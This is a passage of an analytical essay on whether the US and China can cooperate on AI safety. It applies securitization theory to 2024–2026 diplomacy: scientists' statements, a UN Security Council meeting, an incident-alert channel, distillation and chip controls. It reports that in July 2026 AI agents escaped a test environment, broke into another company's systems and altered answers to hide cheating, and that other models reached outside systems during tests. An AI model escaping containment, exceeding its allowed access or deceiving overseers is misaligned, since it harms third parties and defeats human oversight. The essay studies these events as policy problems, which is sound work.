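Officials decide on political grounds which safety research rivals may share, so some scientists and diplomats have tried to change what those officials think they are protecting. They still speak of danger and survival, but say that AI threatens humanity or could arm an enemy that both Washington and Beijing fear. If this works, treating AI as a security issue could help American and Chinese engineers cooperate instead of hindering them.

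### Why humanity is a weak referent object

Buzan and Wæver examined claims of this kind in a 2009 article on macrosecuritization, which is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Buzan and Wæver argued that middle-sized groups such as states and civilizations last better as referent objects than humanity does. This may be because opposing a clearly defined outsider strengthens the sense of belonging among a state's members, and humanity has no such outsider. That may also partly explain Buzan's puzzle about asteroids, since preparing for an asteroid doesn't identify an enemy.

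A macrosecuritization places smaller fears within a larger one without abolishing them. During the Cold War, governments on both sides treated local wars in Africa and Asia as parts of one struggle. A warning that AI threatens humanity would have to do the same with national fears about AI, so that a Pentagon planner saw Chinese military AI as part of a larger problem. But the planner already has a named opponent, a budget and a chain of command for dealing with Chinese military AI, and nothing comparable for the threat to humanity.

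Nathan Sears's dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines why states fail to securitize existential threats to humanity. Sears found that great powers may reach a consensus when narratives about humanity's survival prevail. When narratives about national security prevail, rivalry leads them to put their own power first. Sears considers this the main reason that past attempts to securitize such threats failed.

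In June 1946 the United States proposed the first plan for controlling atomic energy. A UN authority would control all dangerous nuclear work in the world, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments said they were protecting the world from the same weapon, but each wanted the other to take the first risk.

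How often such attempts fail depends on what counts as success. Judged by membership, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 succeeded, since nearly every country has joined it. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, and the convention still has no system for verifying compliance. Under a more demanding standard, an attempt succeeds only if the great powers accept limits they would otherwise have refused and the danger falls as a result, so signing a declaration is not enough.

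Sears's finding is plausible, but it has the same weakness as the realist explanation of why states refuse to cooperate. A hostile relationship could produce both the nationalist stories and the failed negotiations, in which case changing the story would achieve little. To show that the story matters, a researcher would have to establish which story prevailed before knowing how the negotiations ended.

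### The scientists' warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Some Chinese scientists signed too, including Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University.

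Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because it says that AI could end humanity and puts it in the same class as nuclear war. That seems generous, since the statement has the mortal danger that the Copenhagen School looks for in a security argument, but no point of no return and no way out. It includes no specific request, so people with very different views on policy could easily sign it, and a government could easily agree with it and change nothing.

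The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China signed that November, adopted some of this language, mentioning the potential for "catastrophic" harm. But the two countries kept racing each other. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump saying in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Thomas Greminger, the Swiss ambassador who wrote the article, still thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring the two rivals together, as it has on nuclear proliferation and the ozone layer. The ozone layer is a poor precedent, because no army needed ozone-destroying chemicals to keep up with a rival.

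The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, have gone further than the 2023 statement. Their participants include Bengio and Andrew Yao, a leading figure in China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The meetings have produced increasingly specific requests:

- Near Oxford in October 2023, the participants asked governments to register the largest models, and asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
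- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers.
- In Venice in September 2024, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification.
- In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before deploying it, and again called for red lines that outsiders can verify.

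Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the first three statements and call them risk-based macrosecuritization. In them, scientists warn of existential danger to humanity but ask for registration, research and testing, which civilian agencies can manage. This suits functionalism better than most talk of survival does, because it gives specialists a reason to cooperate without handing the work to the military. The weakness lies in the audience, since the scientists have persuaded one another across the political divide but can't commit their governments. Neither government has adopted the red lines as binding rules.

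### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Britain called the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States called another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Council's meeting on September 23, 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

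France convened the UN Security Council meeting on AI after a series of accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached other organizations' systems during similar tests. Puel (2026) reports in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained that he considered the risk serious enough for the Council and thought it naive to assume that companies had disclosed every incident.

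Four people from outside government briefed the Council. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman warned that "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Their requests, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes, were much less dramatic:

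| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with verification and common tests |
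| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do, and more open-source AI |

Most of this is work for specialists. Incident definitions and testing standards are part of what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, the area they rated safest for rivals to share.

Bengio came closest to presenting AI as humanity's common enemy. He said that the agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, and that a human who did these things would have committed crimes. Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was the victim, objected to describing AI in human terms and warned against letting fear drive decisions about it. He had a practical reason to worry about the wrong response. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that when Hugging Face tried to use closed American models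 in its defense, their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead.

### How Washington and Beijing answered

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Both objected to who would be in charge, rather than claiming that AI was harmless. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks say functional arguments overlook this kind of objection.

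China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more receptive. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against major powers that use their dominance to pursue "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and countries to be free to choose their own technology. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported that in another Council debate that November, he urged states to "avoid overstretching the concept of national security".

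Fu's speech shows why changing the referent object may not be enough, since a government can easily turn an appeal to humanity against its rival. Bengio and Fu both spoke for humanity, but they disagreed about what threatens it. For Bengio, the threats were misuse, concentrated power and machines that escape human control. Fu accepted that AI itself carries risks, but he also described the ambitions of unnamed major powers as a danger to everyone else.

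Other countries were divided too. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the companies' warning and promised to put AI control at the center of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Roytburg reported that Pakistan warned governments against using safety as a reason to keep technology from other countries.

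As a securitizing move, the meeting failed to persuade the members whose consent mattered most. Britain and France agreed that the danger justified common rules, but the United States can veto anything the Council does. That same week, however, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, similar to something Altman and Amodei had asked for. Washington evidently would accept a small technical arrangement with its rival while rejecting the global framework the speakers wanted around it.

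The Security Council may also have been the wrong audience. Its job is to deal with threats to peace, so France had to argue that AI threatens peace by making expertise in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Taking incident reporting to the Council makes it a matter for foreign ministers and gives five states a veto over it. In Mitrany's scheme, the people who run AI systems and investigate their failures would have designed the reporting system first.

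### A threat from terrorists and criminals

Terrorists and criminals give the United States and China a shared outside threat, which humanity as a whole lacks. The Brookings and Tsinghua talks that worked on a glossary of AI risks are part of a Track II dialogue (organized talks between unofficial experts) that began in October 2019. Four participants have written essays on whether the two countries could act together against such groups.

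Chan makes three proposals in *AI risks from non-state actors*. The two countries could agree on safety guidelines for models, including limits on what models will say about hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. They could tell each other about people who have tried to misuse models and share examples of the prompts those people used. They could also set up emergency channels in case a group attacks one country and makes it look as if the other did it.

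The guidelines would prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal looks for the least restrictive model. In American jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Even if American companies reduced their figure to 1%, a criminal could still use DeepSeek's model, so each country's protection depends on the least restrictive model available. The guidelines would work only for future models, since nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

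Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants, argues that this kind of cooperation is easier than most because it restricts third parties and leaves both countries free to develop AI. Nuclear history gives the argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union both promoted the Nonproliferation Treaty in the 1960s while they were building thousands of weapons to use against each other. But Zheng notes that nuclear controls worked by restricting scarce materials, whereas powerful AI is cheap and widely available. An agreement between two countries would therefore have to expand to include many more. Pakistan's complaint to the Security Council suggests that some of them might object.

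The UN Security Council's record shows that states can accept exceptional measures against terrorists. Within three weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Council ordered every country to criminalize the financing of terrorism. But states agree more easily that terrorism is a threat than on who the terrorists are. On September 11, 2026, the Council met to discuss terrorists' use of AI and drones and planned to issue its first statement on terrorism in five years. The talks on the text were reportedly tense, partly because members disagreed about naming particular groups, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

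The United States and China have disagreed before about who counts as a terrorist. In 2002 Washington put the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that Beijing blamed for attacks in China, on a terrorist list. Beijing objected when Washington removed the group from another such list in 2020 because it saw no credible evidence that the group had existed in the previous decade. Chan's second proposal could run into the same kind of dispute. Chinese officials might report a user who asked a model how to get around censorship, and an American company receiving the report would have to decide whether it was helping to stop a criminal or to find a dissident.

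The essays also differ on how much politics has to change first. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to focus on particular problems, such as AI-enabled attacks on hospitals or banks, and to proceed in small steps that don't require agreement on political values. This is very close to Mitrany's approach. O'Hanlon endorses Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough unless the major powers act with a shared purpose. He ends with what he calls a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a form of coexistence that both can accept. If technical cooperation depends on that, it would have to wait until the hardest political dispute between the two rivals is resolved.

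Qi's approach is more useful in the short term because the two governments can test whether a small step works. O'Hanlon is probably right about its limits. A shared list of dangerous questions could survive a bad year in relations, but a system for disclosing their own vulnerabilities to each other probably could not.

### National measures that also protect others

One country's security policy can help another without cooperation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, call the link between national and global security positive when states share a definition of the threat and negative when they see each other as the threat.

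Their example of a positive link is a government that fears biological terrorism and tightens screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. It does so to protect its own people, but a terrorist who can't buy the DNA can't start an epidemic anywhere else either. A negative link exists when a state uses AI to gain a military advantage over its rivals. Each country then has a reason to spend more and take less care, and in the extreme case one might attack another's data centers to stop it from getting too far ahead.

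Some measures have effects of both kinds. If Washington makes AI companies guard their model weights to stop China from copying them, the weights also become harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how a government describes the threat and responds to it.

This usefully corrects the idea that only appeals to humanity can make the world safer. It also suggests a path to agreement, since states ended biological weapons programs for their own reasons before they negotiated the convention that banned them. But a positive link is weaker than technical cooperation. The United States could screen every DNA order and guard every model without an American engineer speaking to a Chinese one. Both countries would be safer, but neither would learn how the other tests its models.

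### Who gets the work

A common enemy gives officials a reason to approve joint research, but it doesn't remove their reasons to refuse. In the earlier example of the joint biological weapons test, the official refused because the safety benefit was only 10, while the rival's gain of 4, given a weight of 3, counted as 12. Fear of terrorists could change the decision by raising the benefit above 12. But a warning that AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity also gives officials a reason to want more of that power than China has. If the warning raises the weight on the rival's gain from 3 to 4, the benefit has to exceed 16. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but Trump's remarks about winning show that a leader can take AI's power seriously and conclude that his country should go faster.

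The choice of enemy also affects who does the work. Civilian engineers could do most of the work on only one of Chan's three proposals, the guidelines. Police and intelligence agencies hold the information about suspects, and an emergency channel about a disguised attack would have to reach people with authority over the armed forces. These agencies can cooperate with a rival, and Chan notes that American and Chinese agencies have done so to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. But engineers would work on problems the agencies chose, with partners the agencies approved, much as weapons scientists did in the exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories.

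Naming terrorists as the enemy also directs attention to testing AI models for weapons-related skills, which is among the hardest research to share. Research on why models deceive their operators usually exposes fewer secrets, and the accidents of July 2026 made it more urgent, but a counterterrorism office has little reason to ask for it.

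## The US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to them at a summit in California six months earlier. The White House and the State Department sent the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The delegations met for a day and issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

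In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed on something more specific, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so it was new mainly for China. Neither country was known to be planning to give up human control, and neither offered a way to verify the commitment. But the statement named a particular decision, and both governments published it in matching words, which they have not done for some of their later agreements.

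### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date or agenda. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists run by Stanford's DigiChina project, describes what the summit's new channels would deliver as uncertain.

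According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written around the time of the summit, diplomats and science officials had shaped the first round of talks in Geneva, but trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues for both governments. The analysis attributed the change to the fact that the trade teams already met often and had a stable way of communicating. It predicted that the AI talks would lean toward trade questions, including export controls.

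In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two sides planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. They met on September 20 at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang represented China.

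Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*, 2026). He presented the proposal as a channel for communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The Fudan analysis was therefore right about who would run the talks but wrong about export controls.

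Excluding chips was sensible if the aim was to reach any agreement, because it kept the hardest dispute away from a small arrangement that could help both sides, much as Mitrany would have advised. But it also meant that, in these talks, China got nothing on the AI issue it cared about most.

China did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, its Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The state broadcaster CCTV named He and Bessent as the lead officials. The dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

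### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The American account of the results, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), came out late on the last night, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both:

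| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
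| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The main difference is the name of the technology. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, because Trump dislikes the term "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) both reported that, according to the White House, the two governments had agreed on the new name. But the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

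Chinese state media kept using their own term, "artificial intelligence", afterwards. In a speech that November, Bessent described a dialogue on superintelligence, but Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported it as a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

Both governments almost certainly mean AI in general, because the rest of the two passages matches so closely. The different names could still cause trouble in an emergency. An official who took the American name literally might think the channel was only for machines far more intelligent than people, and not use it when an ordinary model broke into a hospital's computers. A more important problem is that the White House announced an agreement on wording that the Chinese text does not reflect, which is a reason to be careful with other agreements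 that only one side has described.

The two governments also see the dialogue's role differently. Asked on September 28 whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This was consistent with China's position at the Security Council's AI meeting five days earlier and with its support for the new World AI Cooperation Organization. Guo also called the dialogue integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", Beijing's phrase for relations with Washington as a whole. A functionalist would instead want the dialogue not to depend on how the two countries were getting along.

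### A trade channel for security incidents

The September agreement does not define an AI incident. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, while the September texts cover AI (or SI) incidents without qualification. In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's models. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

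The accidents of July 2026 show why the definition matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models for developers all over the world. No foreign government was the target, so under a narrow reading Washington would have had nothing to report. Under a broad reading, it should have told Beijing within hours, because an intruder who altered those models could have harmed Chinese users.

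News reports have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. An AI incident is harder to recognize than a nuclear detonation, because it can look like a software fault, a crime or an attack for days. The company that owns the model will also usually know about the incident before its government does.

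A government that finds out about an accident also has reasons to keep quiet. It might follow a simple rule and report the accident only if

pD > c

where p is the chance that the rival would otherwise mistake the accident for an attack, D is the damage that this mistake would do, and c is the cost of revealing the accident. (The rule and the numbers here are only illustrations.) Suppose D = 1,000 and c = 10. If an escaped agent has reached Chinese networks and p is 2%, then pD = 20, and Washington should call Beijing. If the agent never left the laboratory, p is close to zero, and Washington says nothing.

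A channel that works this way could help prevent a war, but engineers would learn very little from it. Specialists learn a great deal from near misses, which is why aviation authorities collect pilots' reports of them, but a national security threshold excludes most of them. Someone also has to call an event a security matter before the two countries can discuss it, so some accidents that might otherwise have stayed technical could become security issues.

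The threshold is a poor match for the forum because Bessent, Greer, He and Li work mainly on tariffs, investment and supply chains, and none of them runs an agency that tests models or investigates hacking. If a Chinese AI agent started attacking an American power company at 3 a.m. on a Sunday in Beijing, the people who could stop it would work for the company that built the agent, the Cyberspace Administration or a security agency. A warning that had to pass through trade officials in both capitals could easily reach them too late. A direct line between technical duty officers would avoid this delay, but it is unclear who would answer a call.

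There are still reasons to use the trade channel. The two trade teams had met for eight rounds by September, their leaders can reach both presidents quickly, and the alternatives were not obviously better. The Geneva round had more suitable participants but produced no results. Putting the AI talks under the Treasury and a vice premier for economic affairs also keeps the two militaries from running them, which looks like a small step toward desecuritization.

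But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, and an AI safety measure can become one of them. If Beijing knows that Washington badly wants the alert channel, it can withhold the details until it gets a concession on tariffs. The Board of Trade, one of the two new councils, is supposed to identify about $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction for lower tariffs. An angry negotiator could suspend that work and the AI talks at the same time.

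### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. They would also set up a direct channel to alert each other promptly to serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

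The exchange on testing is the part of the talks closest to technical cooperation. Discussing how to make tests reliable would be fairly safe, but discussing how to get a model's best performance on hacking tasks would be much less so. The Americans could begin with their testing center's draft guide to measuring uplift, which the Chinese can already read.

Bessent also said that "our interests will not always coincide," and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent tried to reconcile the two positions by saying that the countries would keep competing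 on AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to the same article.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They were friendly, hugging briefly and holding hands, but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

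The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
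- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The three versions set different rules. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version seems to forbid this, while the other two allow it unless shooting down a missile counts as major. The first and third also depend on what "involved" means. If software proposes 500 targets and an officer approves them all in an hour, the officer has been involved in every decision but has spent an average of 7.2 seconds on each.

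The Chinese account is vaguer and broader. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump* (2026). His statement does not mention armed forces and applies equally to power stations, banks and armies. It is also a proposal, not a report of an agreement. The presidents did agree to draw up an action plan for their "constructive" relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and that plan might contain something more exact.

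The 2024 nuclear statement is the stronger commitment, although the Shenzhen understanding covers far more. In 2024 both governments published the same rule about one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The main evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's account in a television interview and a general remark by Xi. Bessent is probably right that the presidents discussed the subject and did not disagree, but a Chinese officer could not learn from either account what the understanding forbids. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that at the end of November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

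It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue session promised for November took place. Bessent had presented the Shenzhen meeting as an occasion to advance the dialogue, so the presidents' conversation may have replaced a separate session. The Reuters report of his interview afterwards mentions the military understanding but no meeting of specialists. The presidents could agree on a principle in a few minutes, but specialists would have to work out which incidents to report and how to compare tests.

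### Distillation and chips

During these talks, the US government continued to treat Chinese AI as a security problem. On September 8, twelve days before the New York meeting, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. A company sends the teacher a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to predict them word by word. The penalty for each word is

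−log₂ q

where q is the probability that the student gave to the word the teacher actually used. If the student gave that word a probability of 10%, the penalty is about 3.3. Training adjusts the student to lower the penalty, and when the probability reaches 50% the penalty is 1. After enough examples the student answers much as the teacher would, and its developer has saved a good deal of the cost of getting there. The student learns mainly what is in the examples, however. If they are all solutions to programming problems, it gets better at programming but does not necessarily learn to refuse dangerous requests.

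Developers everywhere use distillation, often to make smaller versions of their own models. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials at talks that July had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view is more plausible, because a company still needs good engineers and a lot of computing power to make use of another model's answers.

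The accusation makes joint testing harder, regardless of a test's merits. A Chinese laboratory checking an American model for dangerous behavior would send it thousands of automated prompts and record the answers, which is also how distillation starts. A thousand refusals to help build weapons would be of little use in training a competing model. But a company trying to block suspicious traffic from China can't easily tell testing from distillation, and after an official warning it has little reason to risk letting the traffic through.

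On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions extend to chips in overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne. Renting lets a Chinese company remotely use chips it can't import. Bessent said afterwards that remote access had been "curtailed". China could still buy the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, with a license, though it had ordered few.

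A safety team would also rent chips to test a large model that it can't run on its own machines. The restrictions could stop such work, depending on how officials apply them. The department that issues them has to keep computing power away from China, but it also houses the American testing center, the obvious American partner for an exchange on testing.

Bessent saw no contradiction in this. He said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

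### Whether the barrier held

The events of 2026 count against a simple version of the barrier argument, which predicts that two governments that treat AI as decisive for survival will not cooperate on its dangers. The New York talks went ahead despite an official accusation of copying on an industrial scale, and the Shenzhen meeting despite new chip restrictions. If anything, the fear of dangerous AI gave the two governments something to discuss.

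The full argument, that specialists lose the freedom to choose partners, share methods and publish results, is harder to refute because nothing in the announced agreements gives that freedom back. A treasury secretary and a vice premier led the discussion. The September texts commit the two countries to exchanging views and setting up a channel. In his speech, Bessent added an exchange of testing practices, which he still described as an expectation. None of this is joint safety research. The verification study that Western and Chinese researchers published together in November is closer to what Mitrany had in mind.

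The lack of an announced project is not yet proof of a barrier, because only ten weeks passed between the September agreement and early December. The State Department asked for contacts between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in July 1994, and the workshops did not begin until 1996.

The talks also don't show whether the security label or plain rivalry explains the missing cooperation. An incident alert gives the recipient a large safety benefit and very little capability, so an official following the decision rule introduced earlier would approve it even if they gave heavy weight to the rival's gains. Realists would expect two rivals to agree on alerts and argue about chips, which is what happened. A better test would be exchanges that leak as little as an alert but need specialists instead of leaders, such as a common form for describing AI accidents. If the governments allow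 such exchanges in 2027, the label is a weaker obstacle than the barrier argument claims. If they refuse while still praising the dialogue, rivalry alone would not easily explain the refusal.

### Progress, or crisis management at the leaders' discretion

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two governments also agreed that week to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the AI notification mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow.

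The change since early 2025 supports them. The US administration, which had avoided the word "safety", proposed discussing pre-release testing with China and went ahead even though the disputes over chips and distillation were unresolved. The two countries had stopped after one round of AI talks in 2024, but their presidents discussed AI in May, September and November 2026.

One reason for skepticism is that the meetings came out of the relationship between Trump and Xi, which Bessent praised in his speech as now defining relations between their countries. An arrangement that depends on that relationship can end when either man takes offense or leaves office. Another reason is that in November Bessent still described the alert channel as something the two sides would set up.

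China has a history of cutting off this kind of contact to show displeasure. It suspended several military dialogues and its climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The refused call is the most worrying, because an alert channel has to work during a crisis. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi both warned Trump about Taiwan and called for coordination on AI.

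So far the skeptics have the better case. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which would be valuable, but only while both presidents want it to. Their support may soon be tested. In September they extended their trade truce, due to end on November 10, by two months, and whether it survives seems to depend on their fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the officials who lead the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

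## Ways to take safety work out of the security domain

An AI dialogue that depends on two presidents and a tariff truce could end abruptly. Safety cooperation would be more durable if the two governments stopped treating it as a security matter, which the Copenhagen School calls desecuritization. Neither government is likely to desecuritize AI as a whole while both want the best chips and military systems. A more modest aim is to desecuritize only the safety work. Most of the evidence on how to do that comes from other fields.

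### Wæver's options

In *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization*, Bourbeau and Vuori trace three options to a 2000 chapter by Wæver. People can avoid describing an issue in security terms, respond to a security problem in ways that don't set off a spiral of countermeasures, or move the issue back into ordinary politics.

Avoiding security language works best before anyone has presented the work as a security issue. A university might accurately describe a study of why models fail on unfamiliar inputs as research on software reliability. It is probably too late to do this for AI safety in general, since the White House's list of critical technologies already includes it.

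Bourbeau and Vuori add that a government can rebut a security claim before it becomes another country's policy. Their main example is "peaceful rise", the slogan China used to answer American talk of a China threat. The slogan evidently didn't persuade Washington for long. China's handling of the rivers it shares with its neighbors is a better example, because Beijing combined reassurances about its dams with more openness and some cooperation.

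To respond to a threat without provoking a rival, a country has to avoid the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. Suppose the United States fears that Chinese hackers will use AI against American hospitals. It can pay for more secure hospital software, which threatens nobody. If it instead builds an AI system that breaks into Chinese networks to watch the hackers, China will probably build one too.

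If safety work returned to ordinary politics, a science agency would approve joint projects under published criteria, legislators could question the agency's budget, and scientists could appeal rejections. However, Hansen (2012) points out in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that some security measures become so routine that officials no longer have to justify them, which leaves critics with no claim to dispute. Visa forms and lists of barred partners, for example, remain in use as they are until somebody amends them.

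### Hansen's four forms

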